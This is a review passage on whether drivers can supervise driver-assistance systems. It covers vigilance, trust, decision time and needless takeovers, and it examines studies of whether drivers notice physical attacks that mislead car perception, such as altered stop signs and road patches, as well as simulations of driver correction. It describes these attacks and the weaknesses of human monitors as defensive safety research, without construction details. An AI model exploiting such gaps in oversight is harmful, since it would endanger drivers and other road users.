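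One reason is that physical skills fade without practice. Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing, and those in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. Someone who must act within seconds has little information to go on. Automation can make this worse by hiding a developing fault, compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concludes that failures lasting only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant where this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

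Most car owners still drive by hand some of the time, so their steering skills probably fade less than a plant operator's manual control skills. The problem of monitoring applies more directly to drivers. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, found a similar decline when people monitored the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. Participants detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and reacted to them more slowly. By the end they detected 30 percent fewer than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

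Researchers disagree about why vigilance falls. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, emphasise that monotonous motorway driving gives drivers too little to do. But participants in Greenlee and colleagues' experiment found monitoring demanding and stressful, so it may also wear people out. The cause matters because an extra task might help a bored driver but would burden an exhausted one. Falling vigilance explains late detection better than it explains why a driver would look at an obstacle and do nothing.

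Drivers who are watching the road can fail to step in because they trust the car, and half an hour of faultless driving may be enough to build that trust. Several people who crashed told Victor and colleagues that the car had felt stable or had made no errors up to that point. A more recent experiment, described in Devdiscourse's *AI-powered driving systems may trigger complacency*, found that trust rose steadily with exposure to driver assistance, regardless of what people had learned about the system beforehand.

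A failure may reduce drivers' trust only briefly. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), a simulator study of conditional automation, found that trust fell immediately after a failure and then recovered fully. That recovery could be sensible if failures are rare, but it leaves the driver little better prepared for the next one.

Drivers' habits may also change over several weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when using driver assistance than when driving manually. Two of the three groups did this more in the second half of the trial than in the first, and the third did it often throughout.

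Drivers also need a correct picture of what the system can do, which psychologists call a mental model. In a review for the UK Department for Transport, Cretch, Spray and colleagues (2026) found that drivers had a limited understanding of what driver assistance can do and of their own responsibilities. Ordinary driving can make their mental model less accurate. One participant who crashed on the test track reasoned that because the car had been braking for the vehicle ahead all along, it would also brake for an obstacle directly in its path. But the car could follow a moving vehicle without being able to detect a stationary object.

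*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study from Macquarie University in Australia in which users of automated driving overestimated their readiness to respond and their situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The users also recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving.

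Even a driver with doubts may wait to see whether the car reacts. Of the 16 people who crashed in the third experiment, 11 told Victor and colleagues that they realised too late that they needed to act. One had at first thought the car might handle it.

Waiting for the car to act leaves drivers less time to react, because they can't tell that it has failed to act until the expected moment has passed. In the first experiment, the car braked when it was 2 seconds from the obstacle. A driver in the later experiments who expected braking at that point would have realized that the car was not braking at about the time the low-trust drivers began to steer, and would still have had to react. Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with the same idea that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used for failures of cruise control: a driver who expects the car to brake waits until the obstacle's image is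 growing faster before acting.

### How long a good decision takes

Drivers need time to decide well, even when a voice tells them that a decision is needed. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for such decisions that compares the value of a driver's choices with the value of the best choices available. (A different team wrote the meta-analysis of takeover times.)

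The researchers obtained the values by asking 315 people to rate outcomes from −10 to 10, taking both safety and time into account. In one scenario, the car reaches a junction where another vehicle may be coming. It suggests either avoiding that vehicle or driving on. For these ratings, people assumed the car's suggestion was correct.

| Driver's choice | Car suggests avoiding | Car suggests driving on |
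|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Drive on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

In practice the suggestion may be wrong, so the value of a choice is an average weighted by the car's accuracy, *p*:

value = *p* × rating if the suggestion is right + (1 − *p*) × rating if it is wrong

Suppose the car is 90 percent accurate and suggests driving on. Following the suggestion is worth 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10, and avoiding is worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78, so the driver should follow it. If the car is 60 percent accurate, following is worth 0.08 and avoiding is worth 2.38. With these ratings, the best choice switches at an accuracy of about 79 percent. A driver who overestimates the car's reliability can therefore reason correctly and still make the wrong choice.

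Zhang, Hong and colleagues then ran two experiments, each with 54 people who watched a simulated drive on a monitor and chose by pressing a key. In one experiment, participants had no time limit and the car was 60, 90 or 99 percent accurate. In the other, participants had a time limit and the car was 90 percent accurate.

| Time to decide | Average shortfall from the best possible score |
|---|---|
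| 0.5 s | 48.8% |
| 1.5 s | 38.4% |
| 2.5 s | 24.4% |
| No limit (people took 3.5 s on average) | 15.4% |

The researchers conclude that decisions approach the best available when people have more than about 3.5 seconds. That figure is the average time people took when they had no time limit, and the researchers did not test it as a limit. The gap between people's decisions and the best available ones shrinks gradually as they get more time, with no sign of a threshold. The untimed result also combines three levels of accuracy, so it is not strictly comparable with the timed results.

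When people had less time, they relied more on simple rules. They followed the car's suggestion more often in the junction scenario and chose the cautious option more often when deciding whether to overtake. One participant explained, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear."

When a car fails silently, the driver hears no suggestion and must first notice that there is a decision to make. On the two bends discussed earlier, the total time available was 1.6 to 2.7 seconds. Steering back into a lane takes less thought than evaluating a suggestion, so the percentages don't apply to that task. But a driver who wonders whether the car will correct itself has very little time to decide.

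Zhang, Hong and colleagues also tested whether alarms could improve decisions. Eight people did 12 trials with beeps only in situations where earlier participants had tended to choose badly, 12 with beeps every time and 12 with none. They reached 79.0 percent of the best possible score with the selective beeps, 40.5 percent with constant beeps and 29.0 percent with none. In a further trial, four people reached 79.4 percent with sound combined with a visual display in urgent cases, and 35.0 percent with no display.

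These trials are too small to establish that the alarms work. The larger trial used randomly generated situations, so some conditions may have been easier than others. The low score without alarms is puzzling, since the 54 people in the timed experiment scored about 51 percent with only half a second to decide. The proportion of correct choices was just 4.3 percent higher with selective beeps than with constant ones.

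### When stepping in is the mistake

Drivers can also intervene when the car is right. Hurried participants in Zhang, Hong and colleagues' experiments often chose to take evasive action when the car had correctly advised that there was no collision to avoid. This wastes a little time on a monitor, but an unnecessary swerve or hard braking can create a hazard on a busy road.

Needless takeovers can outnumber useful ones even when the driver is good at telling errors from correct driving. Suppose a car makes an error in one of every 1,000 manoeuvres, and the driver corrects 90 percent of errors but also interrupts 1 percent of correct manoeuvres. Over 10,000 manoeuvres, the driver would correct nine errors and interrupt about 100 correct manoeuvres. A driver who trusted the car less would miss fewer errors but interrupt more correct manoeuvres. The number of takeovers is therefore a poor measure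 of how many errors a driver has corrected.

Drivers sometimes take over by accident, as users of Tesla's driver assistance described in interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. One found it hard not to switch the system off when turning the wheel slightly to show the car that their hands were on it. Another said that if the system jerked the wheel while they were holding it, their grip alone would disengage it.

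Drivers who are right to take over can still do it badly. Bainbridge describes how an operator who is out of practice may overcorrect and make a process swing back and forth around its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether the original fault or the correction is causing the swings. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues that suggests drivers can overcorrect too. Drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle moved further sideways and came closer to a collision than those who had been steering all along.

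Drivers may also use the wrong control. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, after the car had stopped just short of the obstacle, the participant who fell asleep was asked to press the brake and pressed the accelerator instead. When the car braked needlessly in Paula and colleagues' test, accelerating was the right response, but as many people braked as accelerated.

### Can knowledge or experience keep drivers ready?

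On the test track, 55 of the 76 drivers stepped in and avoided the obstacle. Victor and colleagues note that drivers who understand the system's limits, or do not trust it too much, can handle such a situation easily. Mole and colleagues' participants, who knew that every trial would contain an error, always took over before the car reached the edge of the road. In Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, participants monitored more and took over more often when the risk was high.

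Knowledge alone seems to be weak protection, since 16 of the 60 drivers with detailed training crashed. Zhang, Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which a system manual did not help drivers decide when to take over. Bainbridge had already argued that people understand and remember little of what they learn in a classroom unless they also practise it. The training may still have prevented some crashes, but Victor and colleagues had no comparison group that faced the obstacle with neither instruction about the system's limits nor automatic braking, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

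The evidence is mixed on whether experiencing a system's limits helps drivers step in later. In the June 2026 study of driver adaptation, people who had already met the system's limits reacted faster to a later failure. In Victor and colleagues' second experiment, however, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 5 of the 16 drivers still hit the garbage bag 15 minutes later. Their trust may have recovered by then, or experiencing a drift may not prepare drivers for obstacles. The drift may even have taught some drivers that the car would correct itself, since six of the 16 did not intervene and the car eventually returned to its lane without them.

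These findings may fit together because drivers stay ready for a particular kind of error when they expect it soon. Recent first-hand experience can create that expectation, but long periods in which the car drives well then weaken it. Paula and colleagues go further, judging people generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognise a malfunction by comparing what the car does with what it should do. That judgement is too broad, because many drivers on the test track succeeded. But more than a quarter of them failed even with reminders and instruction, so the driver is a weak safeguard against an obstacle that appears 3 seconds ahead.

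Researchers do not yet know how much drivers' expectations about one of a car's abilities shape their expectations about its other abilities. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises this question about cars that also talk with their drivers. After a driving failure, a successful conversation could make the driver willing to rely on the car again before its driving had improved.

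## Do drivers recognise that a car has been deliberately misled?

The few studies on this question suggest that drivers seldom recognise an attack. People can often see that a sign or a stretch of road looks unusual, but they rarely expect the car to fail because of it. When the car then does something wrong, they tend to blame its software or the state of the road. Noticing the wrong manoeuvre matters more for safety than recognising the attack, because a driver can correct a swerve without knowing what caused it. Fewer researchers have tested whether drivers notice these manoeuvres.

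### Three chances to notice

Suppose someone has altered a stop sign so that the car no longer recognises it. The driver could see that the sign looks odd, predict that the car will not stop, or notice that it is not slowing down.

A driver may see that a sign has been defaced but not realise that the car has misread it, because people read defaced signs easily and may assume that the car can too. Another driver may pay no attention to the marks but notice that the car is still doing 30 mph just before the stop line. An experiment that asks only whether people spot the marks doesn't measure whether they would notice the car's error, yet papers on attacks often treat people who miss the marks as if they had missed the error too.

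### Seeing something odd in the scene

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a test of whether drivers notice the visual cue alone. Sixty licensed drivers watched simulated driving videos and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal. They thought the study was about driving in different weather. In some videos, the researchers had altered the road's appearance in a way that can make a car misjudge its lane. On clear days, the drivers gave no alert in 80 percent of the altered scenes.

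That sounds as if people were nearly blind to the alteration. But 86 percent of the normal clear-day scenes drew no alert either, so people flagged 20 percent of altered scenes and 14 percent of normal ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way to measure how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, uses both numbers. Flagging an altered scene is a hit, and flagging a normal one is a false alarm. The measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d prime"):

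d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 20 percent lies 0.84 below the middle and a rate of 14 percent lies 1.08 below it, so:

d′ = −0.84 − (−1.08) = 0.24

A d′ of zero means people cannot tell altered scenes from normal ones. With a d′ of 0.24, someone who saw one of each side by side would pick out the altered scene about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

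A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because it depends on both how well people can tell the scenes apart and how readily they raise an alarm. The last two rows of this table are invented to show the difference.

| Viewers | Altered scenes missed | Normal scenes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the study | 80% | 14% | 0.24 |
| Viewers who almost never flag a normal scene | 80% | 1% | 1.48 |
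| Viewers who flag nearly everything | 20% | 73% | 0.23 |

The viewers in the second row miss as many altered scenes as those in the study but are far better at telling altered scenes from unaltered ones. Those in the third row miss few, but only because they flag most scenes, altered or not. How readily people raise an alarm also depends on the effort and risk involved. Taking over a moving car takes more effort and carries more risk than pressing a space bar, so the 80 percent figure may not hold on a road.

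With such low sensitivity, a driver who acted on every suspicion would nearly always be wrong. Suppose one scene in 1,000 has been altered. In 10,000 scenes, people who perform like those in the study would flag two of the ten altered ones and about 1,400 normal ones, so roughly one flagged scene in 700 would be an altered one.

The d′ estimate of 0.24 is uncertain. If each of the 60 people saw one clear-day scene of each kind, a rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.3 to 0.8, or from no ability to moderate ability. The scoring may also make viewers look worse than they were. A press counted as a hit only while the alteration was visible, but a press at any point in a normal video seems to have counted as a false alarm. On wet roads, viewers gave no alert in 85 percent of altered scenes, but d′ can't be calculated because the paper gives no matching figure for normal scenes.

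The viewers of these videos also had no driving error to notice, because the altered road did not affect the car's path. The simulator's built-in autopilot drove the car at about 6 mph, with no other traffic. The paper nonetheless presents the result as evidence about drivers who must supervise and intervene.

People did better with still images in a survey reported in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023). In it, 100 American car owners rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a picture showed a stop sign, or that it showed a road's lane lines clearly. Ratings were clearly lower for the altered pictures than for the normal ones.

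Unlike drivers, the participants could study each picture for as long as they liked, and the questions pointed them to the object that mattered. A low rating may also mean only that the altered road made the lines harder to see, since nobody asked the participants whether the picture looked tampered with. The two road pictures also differed in other ways, such as the size of a truck, although the researchers expected this to matter little.

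### Foreseeing that the car will fail

The same 100 people also rated whether an automated car's AI would recognise the sign or the lane lines, and whether it would drive safely. They expected the AI to do worse on altered objects than on normal ones, but their average ratings stayed above the midpoint of 4. They were most overconfident about the altered road, where they thought the AI would detect the lane lines about as well as a person would, whereas they rated it below a human driver on the altered stop sign.

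Zhang, Chen and Xiong attribute the difference to experience. Drivers cross dirty, wet and patched roads all the time without trouble, so one more dark patch gives them little reason to worry.

In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how well they themselves, and "current AI technology", could identify 11 kinds of road sign. Each sign appeared in its original form, with an alteration that people can barely see, with a visible one, and with its pixels scrambled. The researchers analysed ratings from 166 people, after excluding 64 others for reasons such as failed attention checks.

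| Version of the sign | Average rating (1 to 7), people and AI combined |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 |
| Barely visible alteration | 6.16 |
| Visible alteration | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

Ratings for the AI alone were also around 6 for both kinds of altered sign, although both alterations should make the software misread the sign. People evidently knew that AI can fail, since they gave it low ratings on the scrambled signs, which they could not read themselves. The simplest explanation is that they judged the AI's ability to read each sign by their own.

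The visibility of the alteration made no difference to how much people overrated the AI, although Garcia and colleagues had predicted that they would overrate it most when they could barely see the alteration. A driver who sees marks on a sign may therefore be no more prepared for the car to ignore it than a driver who sees none. This conflicts somewhat with the survey by Zhang, Chen and Xiong, whose participants lowered their expectations for an altered stop sign. The studies used different alterations, and Garcia's participants, who rated 88 images twice in sessions that averaged 55 minutes, may have stopped making fine distinctions.

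We can be less sure how wrong these participants were than the ratings suggest. A 6 on an agreement scale does not translate to an 86 percent chance of success. Garcia and colleagues also took the claim that AI misreads the altered signs from earlier research, which tested particular pieces of software. Participants were rating AI in general, and a given car may do better or worse.

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tested a decision closer to the one a driver has to make. They asked 100 people online to imagine that their car was steering itself, then showed them still images of the road ahead and asked whether they would take over. All the participants drove, and 79 percent had used a system that keeps a car in its lane. The images showed an altered road as it would look between 3 seconds and 1 second before the attack succeeded. In the last image, the car was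 just about to start going wrong.

The researchers tested three versions of the altered road. Even for the most conspicuous, fewer than 25 percent of people chose to take over before the car would have begun to go wrong. The figure was below 20 percent at 2.5 seconds or earlier, when Sato and colleagues assume that an average driver could still prevent harm. For the other two versions, it was below 15 percent at that stage, about the same as for a plain road patch that would not have affected the car. The few people who would have taken over for those two versions were therefore probably reacting to the presence of a patch, not to anything suspicious about it.

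These percentages leave out the most cautious people, because anyone who said they would take over on the normal, unaltered road could not take part. Sato and colleagues wanted to study drivers who are happy to use such systems, and to remove people who answered at random. But the exclusion also guarantees a false-alarm rate of zero on the normal road, which makes the plain patch the more useful comparison. Suppose 120 people had volunteered and 20 had been excluded. If all 20 would also have taken over on the altered road, including them would have raised the rate from 25 percent to about 38 percent at most. The extra takeovers would have made those drivers safer, but would not have shown that they could spot the alteration.

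Sato and colleagues expect real takeover rates to be even lower, partly because a patch on a motorway is further away when the driver first needs to react. However, the survey used still images, which could have made people seem less responsive than they are. Every image came from before the car's error, so the survey measures only how many drivers would act in advance. Drivers who wait until the car starts to veer would have about 1 second before the attack succeeds, less than half the time drivers had in the sharpest steering failure that Mole and colleagues tested.

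People can answer very differently when the object is more conspicuous. In a survey for *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), 80 percent of respondents said they would take over when they saw a physical patch meant to mislead the car. All respondents had driving experience, and 40 percent had driven an automated car. As with the 80 percent miss rate for the altered road, judging how well people tell attacks from normal scenes would require a comparison with their responses to normal scenes. Still, the result suggests that the low takeover rates on the altered road don't generalize to all attacks.

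### Noticing the wrong manoeuvre

Zhang, Chen and Xiong also showed each participant one of two simulated driving videos, each about 11 seconds long, and asked what had happened. In one video the car swerved left on the altered road and hit an oncoming truck. In the other it failed to recognise the altered stop sign and overshot it, without a crash.

Of the 43 people who watched the swerve, 28 described some malfunction, error or confusion in the AI, and 19 said specifically that the car had misread the lane lines. But 24 mentioned the condition of the road, and several thought the altered patch was ice or water.

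By contrast, of the 57 people who watched the stop sign video, 54 said that the car or its AI had stopped at the sign. Only 13 said that the AI had not stopped or that a human had stepped in (an answer could count in more than one category), and only three mentioned a problem with the sign. When asked what information would help a driver take over, 25 people gave answers suggesting that they saw no reason to take over.

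Most viewers missed the car rolling past the stop line, even though they had just been told to supervise the driving in the video. It may not have looked like a mistake because, as the researchers point out, human drivers do it constantly. The viewing angle and the sign's small size on the screen may also have made the error harder to see. The swerve was easier to see and to recognise as a mistake, since it was sudden and ended in a collision. Its viewers were also more likely to say that they would take over, but they said so after seeing the crash.

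For a master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) had twenty drivers each take four short drives in a simulator with driver assistance switched on at 55 mph. The drivers knew they had to monitor the road and take over if needed, but not that the study was about attacks. Something went wrong in the last minute of each drive, and the drivers then answered a question that tested whether they had noticed it.

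| What happened | Noticed it (of 20) | Stopped the car (of 20) | Stopped without having noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright light repeatedly hid the road and blinded the car's sensors | 19 | 13 | 1 |
| The car did not recognise an altered stop sign | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| The instrument panel kept going dark | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights kept switching between red and green | 19 | 14 | 1 |

Overall, drivers noticed the problem in 90 percent of drives and stopped in 46 percent. They braked without stopping in another eight drives and changed lane in one. In the remaining 34 they did nothing, and nine of those drives ended in a crash. With the bright light, seven drivers who knew that something was wrong let the car carry on, although they could not see where it was going.

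The stop sign is the best case for separating drivers' responses to an altered sign from their responses to the car's behaviour. Of the fifteen drivers who noticed that the sign looked different, seven stopped. Of the five who did not notice, three stopped anyway because, Aliebrahimi explains, they saw that the car was not going to. Noticing the alteration was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for correcting the car, though the numbers are far too small to compare the two rates. A test that recorded only whether drivers spotted the altered sign would have counted those three as failures.

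The 90 percent figure is probably too high. The question was multiple choice, and one of the options named what had happened, such as a physical change to the stop sign, so some people may have recognised the answer only when they read it. After the first drive, participants could also guess that something odd would happen in the next one. Every drive ended in an attack, so this study could not measure a false-alarm rate either.

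The 46 percent figure is harder to interpret. Aliebrahimi treated a complete stop as the safest response in all four drives, reasoning that nobody should keep driving a compromised car. But when the instrument panel went dark, the car kept driving normally, and stopping on a 55 mph road is also risky. Drivers who ran the stop sign may have seen that nobody was crossing. Presumably, some drivers who noticed but did not stop had judged, rightly or wrongly, that they did not need to.

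Aliebrahimi summarises an earlier ten-person experiment with similar findings. Half of the participants pulled over when a false engine warning came on, and even people who knew what was happening could misjudge the situation.

### When the attack appears on a screen

Some attacks affect only what the driver sees inside the car, not how it drives. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, tested this with conditional automation, which allowed their 38 participants to look away from the road. Participants did a word search on a clipboard while the simulated car drove along a motorway. In one drive, as the car began to overtake, a demand for £200 in Bitcoin, addressed to the participant by name, filled the central screen. In another, the display silently failed to show the turn signals. The car drove properly throughout and never prompted anyone to take over.

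Nine people took over after the ransom demand and six after the silent failure, a difference that could be due to chance. The rest, 73 percent and 81 percent of those with usable data, let the car drive itself. The ransom demand did make people warier, since only 24 went back to the word search, compared with 32 after the silent failure.

Only one of the six drivers who took over after the silent failure said they had noticed the missing turn signals. Payre and colleagues suggest that the others distrusted the car in difficult traffic and had too little information about what it was doing. That may be right, but nobody took over in a third drive, when the car made the same overtaking manoeuvre without a failure. The missing signals may therefore have made people uneasy without their being able to say why. If so, asking drivers what they noticed will underestimate how much a failure affects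 them.

The car had made no error, so these takeovers corrected nothing. The drivers who took over steered less steadily than the automation did, and one crashed about four seconds after the ransom demand appeared. An attack that doesn't affect the steering can therefore still cause harm through the driver's response.

An earlier paper on what appears to be the same experiment, *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, reported that trust fell after both failures, and fell further after the ransom demand. In the later analysis, scores on a standard trust questionnaire did not differ significantly between the drives, but people who took over had given lower scores than those who did not. Drivers who left the car alone on the Swedish test track also trusted it more, but in this experiment leaving it alone was the right choice.

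### Does it matter whether drivers suspect an attack?

In the survey by Zhang, Chen and Xiong, people generally disagreed that either video showed the result of an intentional attack. They disagreed slightly less about the stop sign than about the swerve, perhaps because ice and faulty software were obvious explanations for the swerve.

Those explanations were wrong but not unreasonable. Software errors and bad road surfaces are common, and real attacks on cars are relatively rare, as Wang, Parker and colleagues (2024) note in *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*. A driver who blames ice for a swerve will be right far more often than one who suspects sabotage, and both have to steer back into the lane.

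The cause matters more once the car is back in its lane. A driver who thinks the car slid on a wet patch may immediately switch the automation back on. If someone has altered the road or has access to the car's systems, the next error could follow within seconds. Wang and colleagues' list of ideal responses to an attack includes slowing down, using the hazard lights, pulling over and shutting down the car's network services. Only the last depends on suspecting an attack. A driver who pulls over after any unexplained swerve gets most of the benefit without working out whether anyone caused it.

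### What makes drivers more likely to notice

Visible cues help to some extent. In the survey by Sato and colleagues, takeover rates were highest for the most conspicuous version of the altered road, and they rose as the car got closer. But visible marks on a sign did not make people doubt that AI could read it. A badly placed cue can even make things worse. *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, by Ban and Jeon, reviews other work by Payre and colleagues in which some drivers stared at the ransom demand for more than 12 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 375 metres.

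Abrupt manoeuvres are easier to notice than gradual ones or ones the car fails to make. Viewers understood a swerve into a truck but not a car rolling past a stop sign. But abrupt errors also leave drivers the least time to respond, as on the bend that Mole and colleagues studied. Most drivers may therefore be unable to correct the errors that are easiest to notice, and they may not notice gradual errors that they have plenty of time to correct.

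Prior knowledge seems to help drivers most when it is about the consequences of an attack rather than the attack itself. Of Aliebrahimi's four events, the traffic lights produced the most stops, probably because every driver already knows what can happen at a junction when the lights are unreliable. Drivers didn't need to understand how the lights had failed.

The evidence that cybersecurity knowledge helps is weaker. Aliebrahimi found that people who knew more security terms, or who thought security tools were important, tended to score higher on situation awareness. But most of the situation awareness questions were about ordinary details, such as the colour of the car behind, and the analysis did not relate knowledge to whether people stopped the car. It also included 28 comparisons among 20 people, of which about seven were significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance.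 Training on attacks specifically has shown some promise in simulators, both in the study by Wang and colleagues and in Petkac's *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks* (2026).

Familiarity with failures may also change where drivers look. Ban and Jeon describe an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which conditional automation repeatedly failed without an alert. During the first failure, drivers looked mostly at the instrument panel and were slow to look back at the road. After several failures, they spread their gaze more evenly over the relevant parts of the road. Few drivers will ever experience an attack, so they would have to learn this from ordinary faults or practice.

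Most basically, drivers need to be watching the road, because otherwise they can see neither the cue nor the manoeuvre. Ban and Jeon tested 45 people in a simulated car with high automation and found that those doing other tasks were less aware of the road and slower to respond to an attack. They also summarise a driver assistance experiment by Fangda Zhang and colleagues, which included false sirens, false dashboard messages and unintended lane changes. Drivers who received explicit warnings looked at the road and the car's display more often and braked sooner. When the car gave no sign of a problem, drivers were slow to look up from other tasks, and some never intervened.

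Watching the car's display is a poor substitute for watching the road, because the display normally relies on the same false estimate as the steering. In the survey for *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, 99 percent of respondents said they would like to look at the display while driving, and a third said they would do so for most of the trip.

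## How many crashes would driver correction prevent in a misled car?

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a driver who reacts 2.5 seconds after a sign of danger prevents between 40 and 69 percent of a misled car's accidents, depending on how the car errs. The driver was also simulated, using rules with assumed reactions, so real drivers could do better or worse.

### Six traffic situations and three kinds of error

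Chen and colleagues ran OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, in the driving simulator MetaDrive. In each run the car cruises at 50 mph on a dry highway in good light and catches up with a slower vehicle that starts 60 or 230 metres ahead. The researchers took six scenarios from an official American list of high-risk situations. In four of them the vehicle ahead holds 30 mph, speeds up from 30 to 40 mph, slows from 40 to 30 mph, or brakes suddenly to a stop. In the fifth, a vehicle cuts in from the next lane, and in the sixth, the nearer of two vehicles ahead moves out of the lane.

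The researchers inserted false values into the output of the software that interprets the camera image, rather than staging attacks. The sizes of the errors came from earlier attack studies. A distance fault makes the car overestimate the distance to the vehicle ahead by 10 to 38 metres. A steering fault makes the car follow a slightly wrong curve and drift out of its lane. A combined fault does both. Chen and colleagues note that only some attacks make a car drive unsafely, so their results apply to attacks that have already succeeded.

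They then added safeguards, alone and in combination:

- Automatic emergency braking, which brakes harder in stages as the time to collision falls. One version has its own sensor and another uses the same false data as the rest of the car.
- A command limiter, modelled on OpenPilot's own, which blocks extreme commands such as acceleration above 2 metres per second squared.
- A machine-learning controller, which replaces OpenPilot's commands when the two have disagreed for long enough.
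- The simulated driver.

The simulated driver brakes hard without steering in response to a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, a gap of less than about one vehicle length, a speed more than 10 percent over the limit, or a vehicle cutting in. The driver steers back to the middle of the lane after a lane departure warning, or when the car is within half a metre of a lane line. Each action comes 2.5 seconds after its trigger, a delay the researchers took from policy guidelines and earlier studies.

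### What each safeguard prevented

Without safeguards, every run with a fault ended in an accident. Chen and colleagues count leaving the lane as an accident even if the car hits nothing, so "accidents prevented" is a more accurate label for their results than "crashes prevented".

| Safeguards | Distance fault | Steering fault | Combined fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
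| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking with false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Driver and command limiter | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, limiter and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Driver, limiter and emergency braking with false data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Machine-learning controller | 33% | 40% | 23% |

The results are clearest for distance faults. Emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident, while the driver alone prevented fewer than half. The separate sensor mattered because emergency braking that relied on the false data activated in only 19 percent of runs, though it prevented the accident in each of those.

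Real emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 52 percent, not 100 percent, in American cars built from 2021 to 2023, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. That figure covers ordinary traffic, including varied weather and odd angles, while the simulated system had perfect distance data and a dry road.

Emergency braking prevented about 40 percent of accidents from steering faults, even though it cannot steer the car. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was also accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left the lane. With no vehicle ahead, the same drift would have carried the car over the line.

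Something similar may explain why the simulated driver did best with the combined fault, which should be the hardest. The driver braked in 64 percent of those runs, compared with 30 percent of runs with a steering fault alone. A false distance gives the driver more reasons to brake, and a stopped car cannot drift out of its lane. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation.

They also varied the driver's delay, with no other safeguard active.

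| Delay after the trigger | Distance fault | Steering fault | Combined fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

A quick reaction helps most with steering faults, where a driver who reacted in 1.0 second prevented 77.5 percent of accidents, compared with 40 percent for one who took 3.5 seconds. Nearly all the benefit of reacting faster than 2 seconds came from cutting reaction time from 1.5 seconds to 1.0.

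### Which differences could be chance

Each percentage should come from 120 runs, since Chen and colleagues repeated each of the six scenarios ten times from each of the two starting distances. With that many runs, two percentages near 50 percent can differ by almost 13 points through chance alone. Chance could therefore explain the difference between the driver and emergency braking for steering faults (48 percent against 41), as well as the driver's lead over the machine-learning controller for distance and steering faults. The paper's conclusion that human intervention may work better than machine learning thus rests mainly on the results for the combined fault.

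The true margin could be much wider, because repeats of the same scenario may not be independent. Even with no fault, the car had an accident in 12 of 120 runs, and ten of those accidents happened in the 20 runs where the vehicle ahead braked to a stop. The car would crash in exactly ten of those 20 runs if it always crashed from one starting distance and never from the other. If repeats usually turn out alike, each cell has closer to 12 independent results than 120, and a difference of 30 points could depend on a few scenarios.

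Accidents also happened without faults, so some of the accidents in the main experiment would probably have happened even if nobody had misled the car.

The published numbers also contain at least one mistake. For the driver alone with a distance fault, the paper lists forward collisions in 51.17 percent of runs, lane departures in 0.83 percent and no accident in 40 percent, which add up to only 92 percent. No whole number of collisions in 120 runs gives 51.17 percent. A digit was probably mistyped, since 71 collisions would give 59.17 percent and bring the total to 100. The 40 percent figure also appears in the results for different delays. A few other percentages are impossible with 120 runs. One of them, 47.27 percent, fits 52 successes in 110 runs, which suggests that some cells are missing runs.

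Counting accidents also leaves out near misses. In Chen and colleagues' table, a run counts as a full success even if the simulated driver stops just short of the vehicle ahead. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), which simulates how vehicles in traffic react to false messages, found cases where dangerously close encounters increased while the number of collisions stayed the same.

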